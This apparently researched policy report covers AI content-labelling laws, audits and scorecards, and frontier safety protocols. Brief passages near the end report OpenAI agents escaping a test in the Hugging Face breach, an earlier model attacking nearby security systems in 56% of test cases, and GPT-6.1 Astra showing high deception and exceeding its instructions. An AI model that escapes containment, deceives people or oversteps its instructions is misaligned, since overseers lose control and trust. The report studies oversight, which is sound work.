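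Adobe co-founded C2PA and had attached credentials to the output of its Firefly image generator for years, so it already supported provenance before the law. The law seems to have changed how many of Adobe's tools attach credentials and whether customers can avoid them. Previously, a customer who wanted unmarked images could use Adobe tools that didn't attach credentials. Synthesia's decision in July to turn credentials on by default, after complaining of their cost, fits the same pattern.

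Adobe also appears to have designed its metadata around California's law rather than the EU code. The metadata may record the AI system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier for each use. California requires providers to include all of these in the hidden disclosure. The EU code makes the system's name and the time optional and does not mention a unique identifier among the recommended information.

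### Detectors at six of 13 companies

The laws also require companies to help the public find the marks, and compliance with this requirement was much slower. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors at 13 companies whose generators had enough users to fall under California's law. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven did not appear to have one. Of the six that did, only one had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator.

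Six of the 13 companies had signed the EU code: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The number of signatories probably matches the number of companies offering a public detector only by coincidence, because TikTok offers one but hasn't signed. The census also can't show the overall compliance rate among providers, since it covered only large or well-known ones, which have the most staff to build such tools.

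The EU's duty did not yet apply to systems already on sale, so August was early to judge European compliance. California's duty applied immediately. If seven of 13 prominent companies did not meet it, a precise law with penalties did not get most of them to comply promptly. Some companies may have been late because a detector takes more work than a metadata field, or because they doubted that anyone would enforce the law in its first month.

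EBU Spotlight suggested that the US midterm elections in November, as well as the law, may have influenced companies to release the detectors they did.

Text detectors are scarcer. Anthropic gives access only to some businesses and to approved groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and OpenAI requires an application. The code permits these restrictions because text detectors make more mistakes, and a false result could lead to an unfair accusation against a student or writer. Most readers therefore can't yet check whether a watermarked article came from a chatbot.

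### Labelling laws in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It applies to generative AI systems that are accessible in California and have more than 1 million monthly users, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. The act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it can't be the reason Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking text.

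China's rules go further and took effect earlier. Since 1 September 2025, the country's labelling measures have required AI services to put visible labels on many kinds of synthetic content and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels and tell viewers what they find. If the hidden label is missing, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares that AI made it, and as suspected AI-generated when the platform itself finds traces of AI.

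| | EU (Article 50) | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026; 2 December for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Covers text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden marks | Required | Required | Required |
| Visible labels | Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some text | Providers must offer users the option | Required for many kinds of content |
| Platforms must tell viewers about marks on users' posts | Not directly | From January 2027 | Yes |

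China's labelling rules have no voluntary code for companies to sign, so they suggest what a legal duty might achieve alone. Major Chinese platforms, including WeChat and Douyin, announced labelling features as the rules took effect. These announcements are evidence of policy and some implementation, but they don't show how many synthetic posts carry a label. Chinese regulators also have far more control over platforms than European or American regulators do, so the same rules might achieve less elsewhere.

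The EU regulates platforms mainly through a different law, the Digital Services Act, which lists labels as one of several measures that very large platforms may take against risks such as deepfakes. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, examined the moderation decisions that platforms reported to the EU under the heading of synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. The platforms reported about 130 million removals and 19 million demotions but only 1.4 million labels, less than 1% of the total. These figures can't show how often platforms label AI content, because they cover only reported decisions, and a platform may have removed a synthetic post for an unrelated reason. But they suggest that platforms won't necessarily choose labels when the law allows alternatives.

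### Cause, ratification or lighter supervision

The companies often describe the law as following what they already do. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) presents the code as building on work the company had already done, and Google and Meta made similar statements. This is largely true for images, since Google and OpenAI were putting signed metadata and watermarks on theirs by May 2026, the month before the code required both.

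But May 2026 was also two months after the second draft proposed two layers and nearly two years after the EU adopted the Act, so OpenAI may have added SynthID partly because it expected the rule. The same may be true of Instagram's improvement between March and September. Dates alone can't show whether the expected rule influenced either company, because companies can prepare for a law and then describe the result as voluntary.

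The prospect of lighter supervision best explains why companies signed the code. Google signed even though it thought the code was disproportionate, which makes sense if proving compliance another way would have been worse. Regulatory pressure also seems to have drawn firms in other industries into voluntary schemes such as ISO 14001. But lighter supervision can't explain Adobe's changes, because Adobe gave up that benefit by not signing.

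Researchers could test the effect of the code, as distinct from the law, by comparing signatories with non-signatories that have the same legal duty. For example, they could check whether xAI's Grok marks its text as reliably as ChatGPT does in the EU after 2 December. If it does, the duty explains the marking and the code mainly reduces paperwork. If it doesn't, either the code helps or the companies most willing to comply were the ones that signed.

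### Lock-in and privacy

Some critics think a legal duty could speed up adoption but also make it worse, because a mandate may commit companies to immature technology. The C2PA standard, for example, has known security flaws. The code's measures on marking don't name C2PA, but IPTC interprets the code's recommendations on richer metadata as referring to it. Companies looking for the easiest way to comply may therefore adopt C2PA despite its flaws.

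The code lets signatories use other techniques, or a single one, if they can prove to the authorities that it performs at least as well. The AI Office will also review the code at least every two years. Google objected to this performance test in the second draft, asking "At least the same as what?" The final version keeps the comparison but lets companies rely on their own documented tests until recognised benchmarks exist. A small company with a better technique would still have to persuade regulators, which it could avoid by buying a standard watermark. The risk of lock-in therefore remains, though it is smaller than under a law that names a technology.

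A rigid duty can also cause the wrong text to be marked. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own writing could add an AI signature to it. Anthropic replied in effect that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to register, but that a translation does carry the mark. Article 50 exempts standard editing, but the exemption helps little if the software can't distinguish standard editing from other work.

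WITNESS and others worry more about people who need to remain anonymous, such as activists and journalists' sources. To protect these people, the code encourages companies to leave private information out of the metadata, bars them from keeping files submitted to a detector, and requires them to limit any optional logging to what the AI produced. Anthropic reports that its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user.

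Adobe's unique identifiers don't name anyone, but if Adobe kept a record of which account made each file, anyone with access to it could trace a file to a person. The code requires signatories to forbid users from intentionally removing the marks, except for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research. Protecting a source is not among those examples, so an editor who strips the metadata from a whistleblower's AI-edited video, as IPTC advises newsrooms to do, might have to argue that this purpose is legitimate.

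## Do audits, conformance tests and public scores raise adoption?

Regulators can only fine companies for failures that someone detects. Where no law applies, the pressure on a company depends even more on who checks its conduct and on the consequences of a bad result. Public scoring has led some AI companies to publish more about their models. There is much less evidence that any check has changed how companies build or release those models, partly because most checks cover documents rather than products.

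| Kind of check | Who checks | Cost of failure | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The company itself | Possible removal from a public list | G7 reporting framework |
| Outside scoring | Researchers or campaigners | A low public grade | Foundation Model Transparency Index, AI Safety Index |
| Conformance testing | The body behind a technical standard | No certificate, so other software may not trust the product | C2PA conformance programme |
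| Accredited certification | An auditor that a national body has approved | Loss of the certificate | ISO/IEC 42001 |

Self-reporting isn't strictly verification, since nobody else checks the answers. It does show how companies behave when publicity is the only pressure on them.

### Self-reports under the G7 code

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which recommends 11 actions such as managing risks and authenticating content. The OECD has run a reporting framework for the code since February 2025. Organisations answer 39 questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers.

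According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They don't check whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants if it goes more than a year without reporting or acts inconsistently with its report. Removal for inconsistency would be a real penalty, but someone outside the OECD would probably have to discover the inconsistency.

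At the end of November 2026, the OECD listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first 19 organisations to file, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and all four appear to have filed again in 2026. Amazon filed in October 2025 but not in 2026. Meta, Mistral and xAI had never filed.

Meta and Mistral both helped shape the framework but did not file a report in the first round. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that advised on the framework's design filed one in that round. Helping to design the framework was therefore a poor predictor of using it.

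Recruitment by governments seems to have mattered more. Nine of the 25 reports in 2025 came from Japan, which had started the process during its G7 presidency, and none came from France. In 2026, when France held the presidency and hosted the launch of a revised framework in Paris, ten French organisations filed. Most of the new filers, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelance marketplace Malt, were not large AI developers.

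More than 50 organisations pledged at the Paris launch to complete a report (OECD, 2026). About 20 had done so six months later. Amazon, Mistral and the Japanese telecoms operator SoftBank were among those that had not.

It is hard to tell whether reporting changed what companies did. OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, many of whom said that coordinating departments and clarifying roles was as valuable as publishing the report. These are the companies' own accounts, and the reports provide little evidence to check them against. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations didn't clearly separate existing practices from planned ones, and rarely gave figures such as error rates. This was partly because many of the questions asked only whether an organisation did something.

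### The Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 for disclosing specific facts about their main model, such as where the training data came from. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

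The rise in 2024 is the clearest case of a check changing what AI companies did. That year the researchers stopped relying on already public information and asked companies to write their own reports. Fourteen agreed, and on average each published new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators. They did so because the researchers asked, so a general trend towards openness is unlikely to explain the rise.

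The fall in 2025 had several causes. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made many of the others stricter. Participation also halved, to seven companies, and the researchers wrote reports on six others from public sources. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, close to the previous year's average of 58, while the other six averaged 25.

Some of that gap exists because companies that decline to write a report also tend to be more secretive, but much of it probably reflects how the researchers gathered the information. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can meet only by making something public, such as its terms of use. On those, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, a much smaller difference.

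Some companies disclosed less even though they knew the researchers would score them again. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing how much data it used for training, though it still had the third-highest score. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and its score halved.

By contrast, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and the score of Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want assurances about a model because they take on some of its risks. If so, the index gave these companies a way to advertise something their customers already valued.

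The 2025 scores also show a selection effect, in which more transparent companies were more likely to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Companies that signed scored 11 points higher on average than those that did not. But the EU published the code in July 2025, after companies had written their reports, so Wan and colleagues believe it had not influenced the scores.

The AI Safety Index covers more than disclosure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathers evidence on companies, and independent experts grade them from A to F. In the first edition (2024), Anthropic received a C and the other five companies D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The later grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety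 Index* (2026).

| Company | Transparency Index, 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | C+ | C |
| Google | 47 | 41 | C | C |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | D | D+ |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Not graded | F |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | D | F |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Not graded | Not graded |

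The safety grades are easier to compare over time, because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over from the previous edition. The two new indicators, on major safety incidents and military uses of AI, could each have lowered grades. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

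Meta's grade improved after it published a more detailed safety framework. The index may have encouraged Meta to publish it, but legal deadlines are at least as good an explanation. The institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as deadlines in the US and EU approached.

Companies' willingness to talk to the scorers also affects their scores. The five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai) received the five highest scores. Taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give graders evidence they would otherwise lack. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to describe them.

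### C2PA's conformance programme

A conformance test examines a product in more detail than either scorecard does. C2PA, the coalition behind the main provenance standard, opened its conformance programme in June 2025, according to the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group. A tool that creates Content Credentials must show that it writes and signs them correctly and keeps its signing keys secure. Software that reads credentials must interpret them correctly.

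Programme staff decide whether to accept a product, and approved certificate authorities then issue the certificates it needs to sign files. Each certificate records one of two assurance levels, based on how well the product's design protects the signing process. For the higher level, a company may have to provide evidence from the device's hardware, and C2PA notes that a product may have to supply this evidence each time it enrols for a certificate.

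The programme was not fully independent at first. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), C2PA planned to let early applicants declare that their own products met the requirements, because auditing was complex and it wanted to start quickly. A company could lose its place on the list for a false declaration, but only if someone detected it.

Since then, companies have had more to lose by not conforming. Before the programme, C2PA kept an unofficial list of trusted signers. An official list replaced it on 1 January 2026. According to *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, a page from the certificate authority SSL.com, software that reads credentials no longer has to accept signatures that rely on the old list. A company can still sign files without passing the test, but other people's software may treat the signature as untrusted.

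SSL.com has also offered conforming products a free lower-level certificate since June 2026, which makes joining cheaper for small firms. Both changes give companies a stronger reason to take part, but they came shortly before the EU's and California's marking rules took effect. Synthesia and Adobe cited the new laws when they expanded their use of credentials that summer. The programme's effect on the value of a signature is therefore clearer than its effect on how many companies sign.

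A product can pass the test and still have security flaws. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. But Golaszewski and colleagues gave a Pixel 10 Pro photograph a false location by exploiting a weakness that the standard permits.

The programme also doesn't test whether social networks keep or display the credentials. A company doesn't have to submit all its products, so one conforming product is weak evidence about the rest.

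### Certificates for AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, not for the AI itself. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. An organisation must assess its AI systems' risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. ISO 14001, the environmental standard that seems to have helped factories obey pollution law, works in much the same way.

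A company that wants an ISO certificate hires a certification body, because ISO doesn't issue certificates itself. The certification body's auditors review the company's documents and then check whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. National accreditation bodies supervise the certification bodies, which gives some protection against an auditor that approves everyone.

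A certificate is good evidence that a company has a working process for dealing with AI risks, but it does not show that a model is safe, because the standard contains no test that a model must pass and no limit on how dangerous it may be. The company also decides which products and activities the certificate covers, and it can leave out some of the standard's suggested controls if it justifies doing so.

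Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. It had published its frontier safety protocol in September 2023, before the standard existed, so certification probably confirmed much of what it was already doing. Certification also didn't prevent Anthropic from later weakening its pledge to pause, because a company can change its policy and keep its certificate if it follows its own documented process.

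Factories certified under ISO 14001 had to obey pollution laws, and better management helped them do so. AI companies may have no equivalent external limit. If so, better management helps them carry out whatever policies they currently have, and certification may not hold them to their promises.

### Checking the wrong level of adoption

Suppose the imaginary company Pellucid went through all these checks. Its web image generator attaches provenance metadata but its phone app doesn't, and viewers see all its images without a label.

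Pellucid could truthfully tell the OECD that it uses provenance tools, and it could earn a point on the Transparency Index by explaining how people can detect its images. Its web generator could pass C2PA's test, which wouldn't cover the phone app unless the company submitted that too. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might ask why the app doesn't follow company policy, but only if the certificate covers the app. Pellucid could therefore do well on every check without telling any viewers that its images are AI-generated.

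Only an upload test like Indicator's would find the missing labels, but it wouldn't show how much of the failure was Pellucid's fault and how much was the social networks'. Most platforms' labelling improved over the course of Indicator's repeated tests, but the EU's new rules were approaching at the same time.

A score can also rise without any change in conduct. Eleven of the 16 White House signatories scored zero on protecting model weights, while eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index disclosed their protections against theft. The two groups overlap only partly, though Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of the new disclosures. These disclosures are useful to the public, but the companies may have had the protections all along, so the weights may be no safer than before.

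Whether members of the Frontier Model Forum look like leaders depends heavily on what the scorers ask. IBM scored 53% on the White House commitments, below all six members, but on the Transparency Index it scored far above the five members it covered. The index has many questions about training data and computing power, which the forum's members tend to keep secret.

### Do scores reward disclosure over conduct?

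Critics can fairly complain that scorecards reward companies for writing about their practices. The Transparency Index is designed to do this. A developer that trains its model on another company's servers can earn a point by saying that it doesn't know how much energy the training used and naming the company that does. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly says that the safety grades do not certify how safely a model performs once people are using it.

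Companies also tend to disclose the risks that are easiest to discuss. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people want. A scorecard that only counted disclosures would give credit for the familiar risks and could hide the fact that companies had left out others. The sample included only listed companies, so Anthropic and OpenAI were not in it.

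Disclosure can sometimes change conduct, however. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a UK rule that required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. But the rule was mandatory, and investors can compare emissions figures from year to year. Most AI disclosures are voluntary descriptions, so they will probably have a weaker effect.

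### Do stricter checks put companies off?

Companies may avoid a framework if taking part exposes them to criticism. When researchers presented a draft scoring system for the G7 reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected. They worried that rankings would discourage companies from reporting and tempt them to tailor their reports to score well.

The figures are consistent with this worry. Reports to the OECD, which nobody grades, rose from 25 to 35, while the number of companies writing reports for the Transparency Index fell from 14 to seven. Microsoft reported to the OECD in both years but declined to take part in the 2025 index. Meta did the reverse, so fear of a low score can't explain every company's choice. Companies that declined to take part in the index gave other reasons, such as being too busy or not considering themselves AI developers.

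Outside scorers have an advantage over voluntary programmes because they don't need a company's permission. Wan and colleagues scored Anthropic, Mistral and xAI without a report from any of them, although Anthropic later commented on its results. A company that doesn't take part may still get a low score, so it has less to gain from refusing. But the results are less accurate, because researchers can't find what a company hasn't published.

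### Who pays the auditor?

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. Accreditation limits this problem but doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to be lenient.

Evidence from pollution audits suggests that false reporting by auditors is a serious problem and that better rules can reduce it. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, and published the results in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above the limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. The share of factories that auditors falsely reported as meeting the limit fell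 by 80%, and the factories in this group also cut their pollution. The researchers changed several rules together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid.

Scorers can have financial ties to the companies they score, too. The Stanford centre that houses the Transparency Index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM came first in 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose the partnerships and say these did not affect the scores. IBM's answers are public, so readers can check them against the criteria.

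Auditors' findings are much harder to check, because companies usually publish the certificate and not the audit report. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations reporting to the OECD state which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked, who did the work and when, and what they found. Customers could then see whether an auditor ever finds anything wrong.

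## How far have frontier safety protocols been adopted?

A frontier safety protocol commits a developer to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, and usually to hold back any model it can't make safe enough. Of the 20 companies that promised to publish one, 12 had done so by November 2025. The best evidence that protocols affect decisions comes from OpenAI, which slowed work on one model in August 2026 and shelved another in September. Anthropic also delayed a release in November 2026, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, so written promises may matter less than the OpenAI cases suggest.

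### The parts of a protocol

The research organisation METR first proposed frontier safety protocols and now compares the ones companies publish. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these protocols share features such as rules on when to test a model, internal and external oversight, and a process for updating the policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example, and its rules on cyberattacks show how the parts fit together.

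1. OpenAI chooses which risks to track. It limits them to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.
2. OpenAI sets capability thresholds for each risk. A model reaches the "High" threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. One way to reach "Critical" is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.
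3. OpenAI evaluates the model. It starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Experts may then test the model in more depth. OpenAI uses a version that rarely refuses requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do.
4. OpenAI adds safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.
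5. OpenAI holds the model back if the safeguards fall short. At the Critical threshold, it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate ones.

OpenAI sets the threshold and runs the tests. A group of its leaders reviews the results and recommends what to do, senior management makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI may invite outside testers, but it decides when a model warrants them.

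Companies measure dangerous abilities differently. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most others. Scores are easier for outsiders to check, but benchmarks quickly become less useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI then built a second test from more recently disclosed flaws, because it worried the model had seen some of the answers in training.

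### Twenty signatures and 12 protocols

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety protocol before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They included the Chinese developer Zhipu as well as the main American developers. According to the UK government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. Four more companies had signed by the Paris summit.

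| Level of adoption | Companies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 | Government list |
| Published a protocol | 12 by November 2025 | The protocols themselves |
| Report results under it | At least Anthropic and OpenAI | Risk reports and safety documents for new models |
| Delayed or withheld a model on safety grounds | At least Anthropic and OpenAI | Company announcements and press reports |

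Eight signatories of the Seoul commitments had not published a protocol nine months after the deadline, although publishing is the easiest part of what they promised. According to Longterm Wiki's *METR's analysis of 12 companies*, METR's December 2025 comparison covers 12 companies, which suggests that hardly any developer outside the Seoul group had published a protocol.

Publishing a protocol does not show whether a company follows it. When researchers scored the 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments, only five had published evaluations of severe risks. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and OpenAI promises to release test results for major models.

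In early 2026, METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. One METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. This is better evidence than a self-report, but it covers one company that agreed to the test, and companies with worse monitoring have less reason to agree.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

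Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

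Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that requirement. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for AI developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for the most capable models. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not steal and misuse the model. Its own plan is to run ambitious security projects, monitor its internal development closely and publish the results with outside review. Completing this plan would not necessarily enable Anthropic to make that argument.

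Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Evaluations had turned out to be ambiguous, so the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments, especially the US federal government, had become less interested in regulating safety. Some safeguards that the old policy would have required might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report's conclusion that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

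Anthropic also argued that a company that pauses alone could make the world less safe. Suppose that a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and that two careless rivals each have a 3% chance, for a total risk of just under 7%. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls to about 6%. Pausing would increase the total risk only if it raised each rival's risk by more than about half a percentage point, for example by removing the pressure to match a safer competitor.

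Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how strongly rivals would react, which is hard to measure. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In 2023 it hoped its example would start a "race to the top", in which a visible sacrifice by one company would push the others to improve. It says its policy has had some of this effect, which is a reason to doubt that rivals would only exploit a pause.

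Competition probably mattered too. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

### Was the original promise binding?

The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But they conceded that people could easily mistake the policy for a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

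Critics found this unconvincing. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying the policy might change as the company learned more, not that it depended on what rivals did. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments.

I think the critics are right about how the promise read, but Anthropic is also right that it never gave up the power to change it. Anyone relying on the policy needed to know both. If a company can withdraw a promise once it looks expensive, the promise may still guide its staff, but rivals and governments can't plan around it.

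On 10 February, Anthropic reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. Despite the timing, the model is unlikely to have caused the change, because the person who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year.

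### Smaller revisions

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some were stricter than the versions they replaced and some were looser, according to its public change log (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Protocol | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Allows six months between evaluations, up from three | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a threshold for helping states to develop weapons | Stricter |
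| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Gives AI self-improvement its own category and drops political persuasion | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the threats that security must withstand | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause, adds regular risk reports and some outside review | Mixed |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Lets an independent trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |

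Before the October 2024 change, Anthropic had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It disclosed both lapses and doubled the interval between evaluations, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Few companies report such small lapses, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so. But the episode also shows that a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by relaxing them.

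Anthropic changed the security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied that standard to its models. It described the change as minor. Outsiders can't tell whether the change corrected an unrealistic requirement or removed one that Anthropic was about to fail.

The newer policy relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met one of them in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons. That goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, but Anthropic grades its own progress.

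### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework faced its first real test in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI slowed the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

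According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls.

It is debatable whether this met the promise to "halt further development". The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, not to the finding about Astra, and some Astra training continued. But the promise applied only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that its new controls were those safeguards.

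This was hard to judge because the framework did not define what safeguards a Critical model would need. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it announced the rewrite on 18 August, when a model might already have reached it. It restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it rated Astra as Critical and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI found the danger, decided what would count as safe and approved its own safeguards in less than four weeks.

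OpenAI's protocol led to safeguards that use substantial computing power and restrict customers, which a protocol that existed only for show would not have done. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. It also limited access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities and warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In OpenAI's tests without its production safeguards, an earlier model given a very hard task tried to attack nearby security systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.

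OpenAI's framework did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Protocols apply strict safeguards only after the developer recognises that a model is dangerous, so one bad estimate can leave a dangerous model without them.

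OpenAI's framework also has a marginal-risk clause, but it sets conditions for lowering safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has developed or released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August or September announcements about Astra.

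The clause is narrower than Anthropic's change because it applies only after a rival has acted, and it requires a public statement. But "more protective than the other AI developer" could be a very low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards.

### The shelved model

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, and OpenAI confirmed, that the company had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

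This is the strongest case so far of a developer accepting a visible loss for safety. OpenAI gave up a finished product and its release date, citing a problem that customers could not easily have checked for before buying.

It is less clear that the protocol caused the decision. Deception is not one of the three risks that the Preparedness Framework tracks. It matters indirectly, because OpenAI can argue that a highly capable model is safe by showing that it rarely deceives people. In August, OpenAI had also begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. GPT-6.1 may have failed a written test like this, or senior staff may have made a broader judgment. Jain's explanation doesn't make clear which, and without the scores outsiders can't tell how far below the standard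 the model fell.

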